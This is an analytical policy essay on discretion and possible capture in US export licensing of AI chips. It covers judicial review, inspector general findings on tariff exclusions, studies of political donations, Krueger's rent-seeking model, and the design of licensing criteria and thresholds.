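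The third decision of that August may affect BIS too, because it rests on the Constitution. Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors used in driverless cars. In 2025 a district judge rejected the Pentagon's reading of part of the statute but still upheld Hesai's listing as a Chinese military company (Export Compliance Daily, *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company*, 2025). Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, reversed the judgment, holding that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the final decision, because the listing harmed its reputation and disqualified it from government contracts. The government's general appeal to national security didn't excuse its failure to do so.

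ECRA's exemption doesn't block constitutional claims, so a company on the Entity List could try the same argument. Its argument might be stronger, because Garcia relied on a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief posted notices forbidding shops to sell liquor to a named woman. The Entity List is also a public notice that stops sellers from supplying a named party. But a foreign company with no property or presence in the United States might not be able to claim the protection, and no court appears to have applied *Hesai* to BIS. The decision probably wouldn't help an exporter who was refused a license, because a confidential refusal of one sale doesn't publicly shame the company or bar it from other business.

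### Whether the exemption is justified

The case for the exemption is that the evidence is secret, judges know little about military technology, the country needs a single foreign policy and the government must act quickly. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue more generally in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has better information and can act sooner. Licensing is a permanent program that mostly handles routine sales, so an argument about emergencies applies to only a small part of it.

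Secrecy is a weak reason to bar review altogether. Section 1260H lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone, and BIS adopted the same procedure in 2020 for any lawsuit over its decisions. Review is poor when the company can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, but a judge can at least notice that a file contains nothing relevant.

The worry about expertise is more serious, but a judge applying the APA asks whether the agency's evidence could reasonably support its stated reason, not whether a chip sale is dangerous. In national security cases, courts defer heavily to the agency even on that question, as DJI found. A license refusal would also give a judge less to check than a listing does, because it may depend on a forecast, such as what a data center in Malaysia will do with its processors next year, rather than a fact, such as who owns shares in WuXi. The APA also bars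 review of decisions that a statute leaves entirely to an agency's discretion. If BIS's published policy amounts to "case by case", a court might conclude that it has no standard to apply, so repealing the exemption without writing clearer criteria could achieve very little.

Nelson worried in 1992 about conflicting rulings. Congress could prevent them by sending every case to one court, as it did in 1988 for appeals against export penalties.

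A lawsuit over a refusal doesn't release any chips while it is pending, so the delay mostly hurts the company. DJI sued in October 2024 and was still waiting for a final answer 22 months later, by which time a chip might have been two generations out of date. Speed matters more for "is informed" letters, because a warning would give the seller time to ship. Under *Hesai*, the government can act first and hear objections later if it shows a particular need in the case at hand. In that case, the Pentagon claimed that a warning would let companies hide their ties to Beijing, but it couldn't explain why this applied to Hesai, which was already on the list.

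Cordell argues that the threat of review would lead Commerce to draft clearer rules and document its decisions better. But it would also take officials at a short-staffed bureau some hours on every refusal, even those no one would contest. BIS denied only about 760 applications in fiscal 2023, and most of those applicants would never sue, because lawsuits are expensive and a chipmaker with other applications pending has good reason not to antagonize the bureau that will decide them.

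On this evidence, a total exemption is hard to justify, but the gains from ending it would be modest. The Pentagon relisted both DJI and Hesai in June 2026, and Garcia left Hesai's earlier listing in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. A court can make an agency give a reason that fits its evidence, but a corrupt official with a good lawyer could often provide one.

### Applications that never get a decision

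These remedies are weak, and all of them require a decision first. The 45-day period for an internal appeal runs from the date on a written notice, which an exporter with a pending application doesn't have. The exporter can't easily treat the silence as a refusal, because BIS's rules don't say that an application fails when the 90 days run out. Suing over the delay is also difficult, because ECRA also exempts licensing from the part of the APA that lets courts order overdue decisions.

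When BIS returns an application without action, it sends a notice explaining what was wrong. The company could perhaps appeal the return, though filing again would probably be quicker. If BIS holds the application instead, the company can only keep asking BIS about it.

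## How officials and insiders have abused licensing discretion

A company that can only keep asking BIS about its application has good reason to look for someone who can get it an answer. No court or inspector general appears to have found that an official granted or held up an AI chip license for a corrupt reason, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because BIS keeps its license files confidential.

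Better evidence comes from other programs in which officials decide, company by company, who gets something valuable. The strongest is proof, such as a recording or a conviction, followed by an inspector's finding based on the files. A statistical association across many decisions is weaker because something else might explain it, and an allegation is only a reason to look further.

### Unrecorded meetings about steel tariffs

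The closest case involves BIS. In March 2018, President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on imported steel and 10 percent on aluminum. If American producers couldn't supply enough of a particular product at satisfactory quality, a US company could ask for an exclusion to import it without paying the tariff. Those producers could object. Another Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration (ITA), made a recommendation on contested requests, and BIS decided. BIS received about 106,000 requests in the first 15 months.

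The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) examined more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested companies. It found no official record of the subjects discussed in any of them. Some companies had planned to bring up information that was missing from the files on pending requests, but the auditors couldn't tell whether the companies did so or whether it affected a decision.

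The auditors also found that within days of hearing from an objector, BIS had changed one of its internal criteria for accepting requests. They expected the change to increase rejections, and they saw no sign that the importers who had to meet the criterion knew about the objector's message.

The rules allowed no appeal once BIS had posted a decision, yet BIS reconsidered several approvals at an objector's request. The auditors found no evidence that it reversed any of them. Companies clearly wanted appeals, but without a formal procedure, only those that could reach an official got one.

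*Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), an audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, examined the files of 115 contested exclusion requests. In 67 of them, the International Trade Administration had not recorded how it decided whether American producers could supply the product. In 41, it recommended denial although the objector had given no information about its plant's capacity. One importer lost its request because an American producer said it could supply the goods. When the importer asked that producer for a price, it got no reply.

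Senior ITA officials could change a staff recommendation without writing down why, and staff would then edit the file to support the new recommendation. In one case, ITA recommended denial although two technical experts had recommended approval, and its officials couldn't explain the difference. An outsider reading an edited file would find a consistent argument for the final decision and no sign of the earlier disagreement.

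BIS also changed the reasons for several denials after posting them, without telling anyone. Two of these denials rested on a finding of sufficient American supply that ITA had never made. ITA had recommended denial because of a supposedly wrong product code, but the customs agency had found the code usable. When the auditors pointed this out, BIS deleted the incorrect language and kept the denials, although its own process called for approval in such cases unless there was a national security concern.

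BIS and ITA objected that the sample was old and that the auditors had handpicked 15 of the cases. But the handpicked cases made the results look better, since only 3 of them lacked a recorded rationale, compared with 64 of the 100 that the auditors chose at random. ITA also argued that everything before its final recommendation was internal deliberation, which no law required it to document. It may be right about the law, but without a record, an inspector can't tell whether officials honestly changed their minds or did someone a favor.

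Objections also caused long delays. BIS missed its target date for 96 percent of contested requests, compared with 33 percent of uncontested ones, and contested requests took an average of 270 days against a target of 106. Some contested requests were probably harder to decide. Even so, an American steelmaker could expect to hold up a competitor's imports for months by filing an objection. GAO found that by 2021 Commerce was deciding uncontested requests in about 45 days, half the time it had told the public to expect.

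The inspector's auditors found bad records and apparent influence, but they did not find that anyone had bought a decision. They got BIS to order employees, in November 2019, to document and publicly post every communication with interested parties about the merits of a request. The auditors didn't test whether employees complied, but the rule as written is much stronger than Under Secretary Kessler's internal spreadsheet of meetings. Posting every contact about a chip license could expose a company's customers, but BIS could keep the same log under seal for an inspector.

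### Political donations and the China tariffs

The administration also imposed tariffs on Chinese goods from July 2018 and had a different office, the US Trade Representative (USTR), decide on exemptions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether companies' political donations predicted USTR's decisions. The analysis was limited to the 7,015 applications, out of 52,747, that came from publicly traded firms with complete data. USTR approved 14.6 percent of these.

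The researchers used a probit regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome when the others stay the same. Besides donations, the factors included the firm's size, profits, research spending and industry, and the type of product. They counted donations from company-sponsored political committees during the 2016 election cycle, before investors expected these tariffs, so firms are unlikely to have donated to win exemptions.

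A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans, who held the White House, was associated with a 3.94-percentage-point higher chance of approval. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a 3.40-point lower chance. For a firm with $10 billion in assets, slightly above the sample's median, these increases equal roughly $60,000 for Republicans and $18,000 for Democrats. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending produced a net 94 of the 1,022 approvals. The number of decisions it changed would be larger, because some firms lost approvals while others gained them.

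Lobbying was also associated with more approvals, but this could be innocent, since lobbyists give officials information they need. The lobbying result lost statistical significance when the researchers accounted for differences between states. The donation results held in that test and others, such as leaving out Republican states or the industries that give most to Republicans. Better information can't easily explain why donating to Democrats would hurt an application, so the researchers conclude that officials were rewarding supporters and punishing opponents.

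This is only a statistical association. Firms choose whom to support, and those that favored Republicans may have differed in unmeasured ways. An exemption also covered every importer of the product, so a favor to one firm could help its rivals. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers note that their findings concern a single administration.

The paper also appears to contradict itself. USTR said it would be less willing to exempt products covered by "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan for high-tech industries, and the paper describes approvals for these products as almost nonexistent. But in its summary data, they make up 62 percent of approved applications and 35 percent of rejected ones. The donation results were about the same in a version of the model without this factor, so the error, if it is one, probably doesn't account for them.

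Fotak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 14,671 of the steel and aluminum requests and found that donations and lobbying made no difference. They credit the program's greater transparency and oversight, since the public could comment on requests and an inspector general was monitoring it. This is encouraging, but Commerce approved 89 percent of the requests in this sample, while USTR turned down most of its applicants, so Commerce had fewer chances to favor particular companies. The test also covered only donations by the companies requesting exclusions, so it could easily have missed any favoritism by BIS toward well-connected steelmakers that objected to requests, which was the auditors' main worry.

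GAO recommended in *USTR Should Fully Document Internal Procedures* (2021) that USTR write down in full how it made these decisions. Even without written procedures, researchers could study the program because the applications and outcomes were public. They couldn't study chip licenses this way because those are confidential. An inspector with access could try, but so few companies sell advanced AI chips that even strong favoritism might not show up in the statistics, so the inspector would have to rely more on the individual files.

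### What companies will spend to get a license

An exemption was worth far more than a typical donation, so companies had reason to spend money to get one. In the five days around an approval, the company's share price rose by about half a percent more than the market's movements would predict, a gain that Fotak and colleagues value at $51 million for the median firm.

In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), the economist Anne Krueger worked out what this competition could cost a whole country. She studied India and Turkey, which issued a limited number of import licenses. A license holder could buy goods cheaply abroad and sell them at home for the high prices the limits created. Economists call this extra profit a rent, and the effort to obtain it rent-seeking.

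Krueger added up the 1964 rents from several kinds of control in India. The largest came from import licenses. An Indian government committee had said that the licenses were worth 100 to 500 percent of their face value, but Krueger cautiously assumed rents of 75 percent of the value of imports, or 10.3 billion rupees. Rents from price controls, cheap credit, railways and public investment brought the total to 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income.

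For Turkey in 1968, she had prices for a sample of goods that made up about a tenth of imports. They cost 1,443 million lira after duties and landing charges, and sold at wholesale for 3,568 million. Allowing wholesalers a 50 percent markup for their real costs left 1,404 million lira as the value of the licenses:

3,568 − (1.5 × 1,443) ≈ 1,404.

This was more than two and a half times the goods' cost on arrival in Turkey, before duties. Since imports at that price equaled 6 percent of national income, Krueger put the rents at about 15 percent of the economy.

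These figures measure what the licenses were worth. To get from there to waste, Krueger assumed that people would keep joining the competition until it paid no better than other work. Suppose that *L* people are needed to handle the imports, *S* people spend their time seeking licenses, and anyone could earn a wage *w* elsewhere. People stop joining when the total income from importing falls to *w* for each of them, or *w*(*L* + *S*). The necessary work costs only *wL*, so the rents are

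*w*(*L* + *S*) − *wL* = *wS*.

If competition for licenses is fully open, the rents equal the wages that license seekers could have earned by producing something. If it is less open, the waste is smaller. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) criticizes writers for often presenting Krueger's upper bound as a measurement of rent-seeking, though the post misattributes India's 7.3 percent to Turkey. In *Rent Seeking in India*, Mohammad and Whalley (1984) included a wider range of controls and estimated rent-seeking at 30 to 45 percent of India's economy in 1980–81, but their estimate also depends heavily on the assumption of fully open competition.

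Krueger's account of how companies compete for licenses is more useful for chip exports than these percentages, which shouldn't be applied to a market with a few large sellers. Where officials had discretion, companies sent people to the capital, paid bribes, and hired officials' relatives or the officials themselves after they retired. The companies that told CSIS they had hired well-connected lawyers to learn an application's status were spending money in much the same way, though legally.

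When governments used published formulas to give out licenses in proportion to factory capacity, firms had a reason to build factories they didn't need. If BIS allocated chips by the size of a buyer's data centers, buyers might likewise build more than they need. A published formula would at least let outsiders see what companies were doing to qualify.

### Licenses as leverage over critics

Officials can also use a license to make a company do something unrelated to the license. On September 15, 1972, President Nixon discussed the Watergate investigation with his chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, and the White House lawyer John Dean. According to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting*, Nixon said that the administration had "not used the power" of the FBI and the Justice Department during his first term, and that this would change. He also promised to "fix"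 a lawyer who represented the Washington Post, and said the Post would have problems because it owned television stations whose licenses needed renewal.

Within months, groups that included Nixon supporters challenged the licenses of the Post's two Florida stations before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. The challenges failed, but the company paid substantial legal fees and its share price fell from $38 to $16 or $17, according to Poynter's *A Rememberance of Courage*. The stock market was also falling in 1973, so the challenges can't account for all of the drop. The tape proves that Nixon saw the renewals as a weapon, but not that the White House organized the challenges.

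In another part of the conversation, in the second installment published by the Nixon Presidential Library, the three men discussed using tax files against Democrats. Dean suggested expanding a general compliance program so that it would catch many Democrats, seemingly by chance. Haldeman proposed pulling Republicans' files as well but not looking at them. An auditor who counted only the files pulled for each party would have seen nothing wrong. To detect the abuse, an auditor would have to follow each file to its outcome. The tax commissioner, whom Dean called a disappointment and Nixon intended to remove, was an obstacle to the plan.

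Drawing on 17 years as head of the FCC's complaints division, Ray (1990) found in *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* that politics had swayed broadcast licensing and disciplinary decisions under both Republicans and Democrats.

In January 2025, the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, reopened complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations that his predecessor had just dismissed, but let the dismissal of a petition against a Fox station stand. The FCC said the three dismissals had been premature. CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval to merge with the film company Skydance because the deal would transfer its station licenses. President Trump was also suing CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. Paramount settled the suit for $16 million in early July. The FCC approved the merger later that month, more than a year after the companies had announced it and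 after Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias.

In September, Carr criticized the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel for remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." That day Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates and needed FCC approval for a $6.2 billion takeover, said it would stop showing Kimmel's program. ABC then suspended the program for several days.

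Carr argues in his defense that broadcasters use public airwaves and have a legal duty to serve the public interest, which the FCC must enforce. He has also said that Trump's lawsuit had no bearing on the merger review, and that the companies dropped Kimmel for their own business reasons. Carr made his threat publicly, but it is only alleged that the threat caused the suspension, or that Paramount settled to get its merger approved. The timing makes both plausible.

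The FCC didn't revoke a license in either episode. A company that gives in to a threat leaves no decision for a court to review, and it may prefer not to say why it gave in. A chip exporter with pending applications and revocable licenses could face similar pressure.

### The Loral satellite waiver

A suspicious pattern can also have an innocent explanation. After the Tiananmen Square killings, Congress barred American satellites from launching on Chinese rockets unless the President waived the ban in the national interest. Presidents of both parties granted waivers. In February 1998, President Clinton granted one for a satellite built by Loral, whose chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was among the largest individual donors to the Democratic Party.

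At the time, the Justice Department was investigating whether Loral had illegally given China technical help while reviewing the 1996 crash of a Chinese rocket carrying a Loral satellite. Prosecutors warned that a new waiver could damage their case. Clinton approved it anyway, on the advice of White House staff and with the support of the State and Defense Departments.

The Justice Department's campaign finance task force investigated the donations and found no evidence that they had bought the waiver. In 2002, Loral agreed to a $14 million fine to settle the separate claims about technical help, without admitting wrongdoing. It never faced criminal charges.

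The suspicion affected licensing long before then. In 1998, amid the controversy over Loral and another satellite maker, Congress voted to move the licensing of commercial satellites from Commerce to the State Department, which treated them as weapons. Most satellites stayed under State's stricter rules until 2014, so companies that had no part in the controversy faced those rules for about 15 years.

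White House memos from the time recorded the prosecutors' warning and the reasons for granting the waiver anyway. They helped Clinton's defenders, but the White House released them only after the press had reported the story. If an independent official had reviewed the file before the waiver took effect, that official could have given Congress an earlier and more credible answer. The review would have taken some days, a small delay for a satellite launch planned months ahead. It might not have satisfied Clinton's opponents, who had political reasons to keep pursuing the story.

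### Routes of capture

These cases suggest six ways to capture a licensing system. Self-dealing has the least evidence. Krueger describes how it works, and critics have alleged it in the 2025 agreement to supply AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, but neither amounts to a proven case. Most of the safeguards below would take officials minutes per application, because they involve writing something down rather than waiting for permission. The main exception is giving notice of stricter criteria, which could lead exporters to rush shipments before the criteria take effect.

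| Route | Best evidence | Trace it leaves | Safeguard that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private access | Inspector's finding: over 100 unrecorded meetings and calls about tariff exclusions | Calendar entries, phone records, and decisions that closely follow a contact | A log of every contact about a pending application, including calls to senior officials |
| Shifting criteria | Inspector's finding: BIS changed a criterion days after an objector's message | Differences between successive versions of criteria, recommendations and decisions | Saved versions with the date, author and reason for each change, and notice to all applicants |
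| Selective delay | Allegation: the FCC held Paramount's merger until it settled with Trump | Unusually long waits for some applicants at the same stage | Dates for every stage of each application, which an inspector can compare across companies |
| Threats to licenses or renewals | Proof of intent: Nixon's remarks about the Post's stations | Public or recorded threats, and reviews that begin soon after criticism | A record of who asked for each review and why, with fixed grounds for refusing renewal or revoking a license |
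| Rewards for political support | Statistical association: donations and exemptions from the China tariffs | Different outcomes for similar applications from supporters and opponents | Outcome data that inspectors can match with donations, and checks on individual approvals |
| Self-dealing | Allegation: the UAE chip agreement | Officials' investments, relatives' jobs and later employers | Financial disclosure, a ban on deciding cases in which an official has an interest, and limits on later employment |

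## Writing and publishing the criteria

If BIS had published its criteria for steel tariff exclusions, importers could have noticed when it changed a criterion after hearing from an objector, and an inspector could have checked each decision against the published text.

Licensing criteria can be rules or standards. A rule determines the outcome before anyone applies. For example, a rule might say that chips below a certain TPP need no license. A standard lists what officials should weigh when they review an application, such as the risk that the buyer will resell the chips.

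### When a detailed rule is worth writing

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to work out the answer in advance, including for cases that may never come up. Standards take more work to use, because each applicant has to guess the answer and each official has to work it out again. The choice between them therefore depends largely on how often the same question arises.

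If detailed criteria for one class of chips took 3,000 more hours to write than vague ones, and saved BIS, the other departments and the applicant a combined 25 hours per application, they would make up the extra time after 3,000 / 25 = 120 applications. At the 100 or so extra applications a year that BIS expected from its January 2026 rule on chips for China, that would take over 14 months. BIS has been changing its chip controls at least once a year, so the criteria might be replaced before then. A rule for small sales to friendly countries would make up the time much sooner if there were thousands of such sales.

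This calculation assumes that officials apply a standard honestly. The administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis was more worried about arbitrary treatment. His *Discretionary Justice* (1969) accepted that officials need discretion but argued that most have far more than they need, and that agencies should confine it by publishing rules without waiting for the legislature. An agency that isn't ready to write a general rule can publish its answers to a few hypothetical cases and generalize later. BIS could publish criteria quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual comment process, but it could repeal them just as quickly.

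### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States has come to licensing chips by formula. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text, divides the world into three main groups:

- Companies based in the United States or 18 favored places, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips there under a license exception.
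- For China and other arms-embargoed countries, BIS would presume denial.
- For everywhere else, BIS would presume approval until it had licensed 790 million TPP of chips to a country between 2025 and 2027, and would then refuse. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this was about 50,000 H200s per country.

Outside the embargoed group, any buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a license.

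Large buyers could apply for trusted-buyer status, which took their chips out of the country's count. Mayer Brown (2025) says that a company from a favored country could use "universal" status to build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed group without separate approvals, subject to some limits. BIS was supposed to decide complete applications for this status within 30 days, and it couldn't impose conditions beyond those it had published. Companies from other countries could get only "national" status, which covered one country at a time and let BIS add requirements based on the location and its risks.

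In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said its three-year plan would "give predictability to industry", and for many buyers it would have. A Brazilian university that wanted 1,000 H200s could tell that it didn't need a license. A Brazilian company that wanted 10,000 could check a public dashboard to see how much of the country's allocation was left, and expect approval if there was enough.

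But the company couldn't know whether its rivals would use up the allocation first. BIS counted chips against the allocation when it licensed them, so an official could have favored one company by processing its application before another's. Reserving places in the order companies applied would have prevented this without slowing anything down. The US government could also raise a country's allocation by up to 100 percent in return for assurances from that country's government, but the provision had no scale for setting the increase. BIS had set no allocations beyond 2027.

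The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the AI Diffusion Rule would streamline licensing for large and small orders alike. Under the next administration, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Both descriptions are fair, because many buyers would not have had to apply for a license but might have needed a lawyer to confirm that.

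### From press release to repeal

BIS said in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but it didn't do so for another 18 months. The web version of its press release said that BIS had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said "initiated". A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reported after the decision that BIS had not indicated whether it would submit the policy.

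BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the meantime, a company that shipped chips without a license required by the old rule was relying on a press release, and BIS could still have used that rule to punish it.

BIS repealed most of the rule on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the provision that extends US controls to foreign-made chips bound for any country. The tiers, allocations and low-volume exception no longer apply.

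### The January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule set numerical limits but left the final decision entirely discretionary. As published, it allowed case-by-case review of a chip sale to China or Macau only if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit products already on the market.

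The exporter also had to make nine certifications. Yang and Shah (2026), in *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips*, summarize them as covering US supply, sales volume, the buyer and its customers, and independent testing. BIS would presume denial for an application that lacked them.

These conditions left room for judgment, even though there were many of them. For example, a hypothetical California company called Alder wants to sell 180,000 of its A2 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. The A2 has a TPP of 16,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Alder has sold 400,000 of them to US customers since 2025. It previously exported to China 300,000 units of an older chip, the A1, which has a TPP of 2,400.

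| Condition | Alder's situation | Why one officer would accept it | Why another would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance below both limits | 16,000 TPP and 4,800 GB/s | Both numbers are below the limits | No reasonable objection |
| On sale in the US when BIS published the rule | Alder added memory to the A2 in March 2026 | It's still the same model | The upgraded version wasn't on sale in January |
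| Exports to China no more than 50% of US sales | 180,000 A2s, after 300,000 A1s | Counting only A2s gives 45% | Counting both chips gives 56% |
| No delay for US customers, given "normal lead times" | Delivery takes 20 weeks, up from 12 last year | Twenty weeks is now normal | Twelve weeks was normal, so customers already face a delay |
| No diversion of factory capacity from chips for US users | Alder bought extra capacity in Taiwan for this order | Alder's production for US customers is unchanged | Another company could have used that capacity to supply US users |
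| No military users, including by remote access | One of the buyer's customers is a university with some defense research | Nothing shows that the military would use the chips | The defense work makes military use likely |
| Buyer screens its own customers | The buyer checks company names but not their owners | Alder had to submit a description of the procedures, and did | BIS's explanation of the rule calls for "rigorous" procedures |
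| Independent US lab tests each shipment | A Texas lab will test 200 chips | The lab can choose a representative sample | Two hundred out of 180,000 is too few |

To apply the 50 percent cap, the officers have to compare total TPP. Alder's US sales come to 400,000 × 16,000 = 6.4 billion, so the cap is 3.2 billion. The proposed export is under the cap at 2.88 billion, but the older A1s would add 0.72 billion and bring the total to 3.6 billion, which is over it. BIS's explanation refers to shipments "of the product", which supports counting only A2s. However, the regulation itself refers to "advanced-node" chips exported to China, which could include the A1s. Counting only the A2s seems the more natural reading, but Alder would be taking a risk by relying on it.

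The requirement that the chip already be on sale in the United States appears in the rule's summary but not in the regulation. Alder's lawyer would probably argue that it has no legal force, but an officer could still give it weight.

Even if every officer accepted every certification, Alder would earn only case-by-case review. The rule lists no factors for the final decision, so Alder could meet all the conditions and still be unable to predict the result.

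BIS could also disqualify a testing lab "at any time and for any reason". Every exporter using that lab would then lose case-by-case review until it told BIS that it had found another lab, so BIS could easily use this power to delay a particular company. If BIS were required to give a written reason, an official would need a few minutes to write it.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumed denial for shipments to China from other countries. Alder would therefore have to bring its chips from Taiwan to the United States before sending them to Shanghai, which would also expose them to the 25 percent tariff.

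BIS could easily remove much of this uncertainty by defining a normal lead time as the median over the previous year, saying which chips count toward the cap, and setting a minimum sample size. It would need to do this only once, and officers would then spend less time arguing. The final decision is harder to define numerically.

### Britain's licensing criteria

Britain mostly uses standards. Its eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which Trevelyan (2021) announced as trade secretary in *Trade Policy Update*, cover weapons and dual-use goods. For some harms, the government must refuse a license if it determines there is a "clear risk", for example that the goods might be used for internal repression. For others, it only has to consider a list of factors. It has also promised not to refuse a license over a "purely theoretical risk".

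If Alder were British, officials would probably focus on Criteria Five and Seven. They would consider whether the chips could damage the security of Britain or its allies, whether someone might divert or reverse-engineer them, and how well the buyer's country enforces export controls. The criteria don't assign weights to these factors. In exceptional circumstances, the government can also refuse a licence for a reason not on the list if the export could seriously harm Britain's international relations.

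Alder could predict what officials would ask but not what they would decide. The AI Diffusion Rule offered a buyer in Brazil more than this. The January 2026 rule offered less at the final stage, because under the British criteria a reviewer could see from the file if an official had ignored diversion risk, which is a listed factor.

Small changes in wording can weaken this protection. The campaign group AOAV argues in *UK's Revised Arms Export Criteria* that adding "if it determines" to several criteria in 2021 made them more subjective and shifted the focus of any legal challenge to the government's opinion. The government told Parliament that its changes to the criteria on peace and security allowed a "more holistic assessment". AOAV's concern is reasonable, since a holistic assessment is harder to prove wrong. But the practical effect may be small, because judges rarely substitute their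 own view of a security risk for a minister's.

Past decisions also help applicants predict outcomes. Britain granted 2,939 of the 2,987 standard license applications it decided in the last quarter of 2021, or 98.4 percent, according to WorldECR's *Fewer than 2% refused* (2022). A typical exporter could therefore expect approval, but a company selling advanced chips to China would learn almost nothing from this average, because most of the other applications were for very different sales.

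### Designing chips around the threshold

The main objection to publishing exact criteria is that companies and foreign governments will design around them. This has already happened with chips. The October 2022 rule covered chips that reached two limits, one on computing performance and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia's A100 was exactly at the second limit, 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month, Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400. The H800 was the equivalent version of the newer H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

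BIS dropped the data-transfer test a year later and tightened the limits on performance. Nvidia then made the H20, which had much less computing power than the H100 but faster memory, an advantage when running a trained model. BIS has since criticized the Biden administration for letting companies export the H20 without a license. The government didn't restrict the H20 until April 2025, about 18 months after the limits the chip was designed to meet. The January 2026 rule included a limit on memory bandwidth, which would have caught a chip with weak computing power but very fast memory.

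These workarounds came from an American company following the published rules. If the thresholds had measured everything the government cared about, a chip just below them would have been safe to sell. The problem was partly that BIS measured the wrong things and partly that it took a year or more to correct the thresholds. Keeping the thresholds secret wouldn't have solved this, because exporters have to know whether a chip needs a license.

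Secrecy makes more sense for the warning signs that officials look for in a buyer. BIS could publish that it considers diversion risk, and keep a list of suspicious shipping routes and ownership patterns in a classified annex. Writing the list would add little delay, since officers must already know what to look for. But people with access to the annex could profit from leaking it, since companies that pay lawyers to learn an application's status would probably pay more for a hint about what the annex contains. An inspector would also need to see every version, to check whether anyone had changed the list to suit one applicant.

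Scheduled updates address the slow corrections. BIS could commit to reviewing its chip thresholds every six months while keeping the power to act sooner in an emergency. Announcing the date of each review but not the new numbers would limit the rush to ship chips before a change, though sellers would still rush if they guessed a chip was about to be restricted. A formula could also update thresholds automatically, as in the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which tracked the best openly published model. A formula leaves less room for favors, but it could loosen a control just as the technology became more dangerous.

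### Published precedents and advisory opinions

Summaries of past decisions can make a standard more predictable without turning it into a rule. The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2022* includes case studies. BIS could publish similar summaries of its chip decisions, but removing applicants' names wouldn't be enough to keep them anonymous. So few companies make these chips that readers could guess the applicant from the specifications.

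Davis's hypothetical cases would avoid this problem. BIS could publish a case like Alder's and explain whether the A1s count toward the cap and whether 20 weeks is a normal lead time. Writing twenty examples a year, at a day or two each, would take one officer a month or two. A later applicant who received a different answer on the same facts could ask why. The examples would mislead applicants if officials didn't follow them, so an inspector would need to compare them with real decisions.

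An exporter with an unusual case can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on how the regulations apply, and BIS commits in its rules to answer within 30 days. The 2009 opinion that renting out computing was not an export shaped the industry for 17 years. In its November 2026 rule, BIS made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. An opinion is much less useful if BIS can later treat companies that followed it as violators, so BIS should protect anyone who described their plans accurately and relied on its answer. Publishing opinions with the confidential details removed would also let other companies learn the answers.

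### Exceptions for low-risk sales

Every harmless sale that needs a license takes up time that BIS's officers could spend on difficult cases. A license exception removes such sales from the queue. It also leaves no individual decision for an official to delay or trade for a favor.

Exempting simple applications may reduce officers' work by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of applications. Suppose BIS receives 1,000 chip applications, of which 800 are simple and take 4 hours each, while 200 are hard and take 40. The simple ones use 3,200 of the 11,200 hours, so exempting them would remove 80 percent of the applications but only 29 percent of the work. Officers could then spend 56 hours on each hard case instead of 40, or keep spending 40 and clear the hard cases sooner.

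A dangerous sale can look harmless on paper. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, according to BIS. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception, 20 front companies that appeared unrelated could have received about 34,000 H200s a year between them. The rule counted all purchases by the same ultimate parent together, but this works only if someone identifies the parent. The exporter had to send BIS the buyer's signed certification within 30 days of shipping, so the chips might have been gone before BIS received it.

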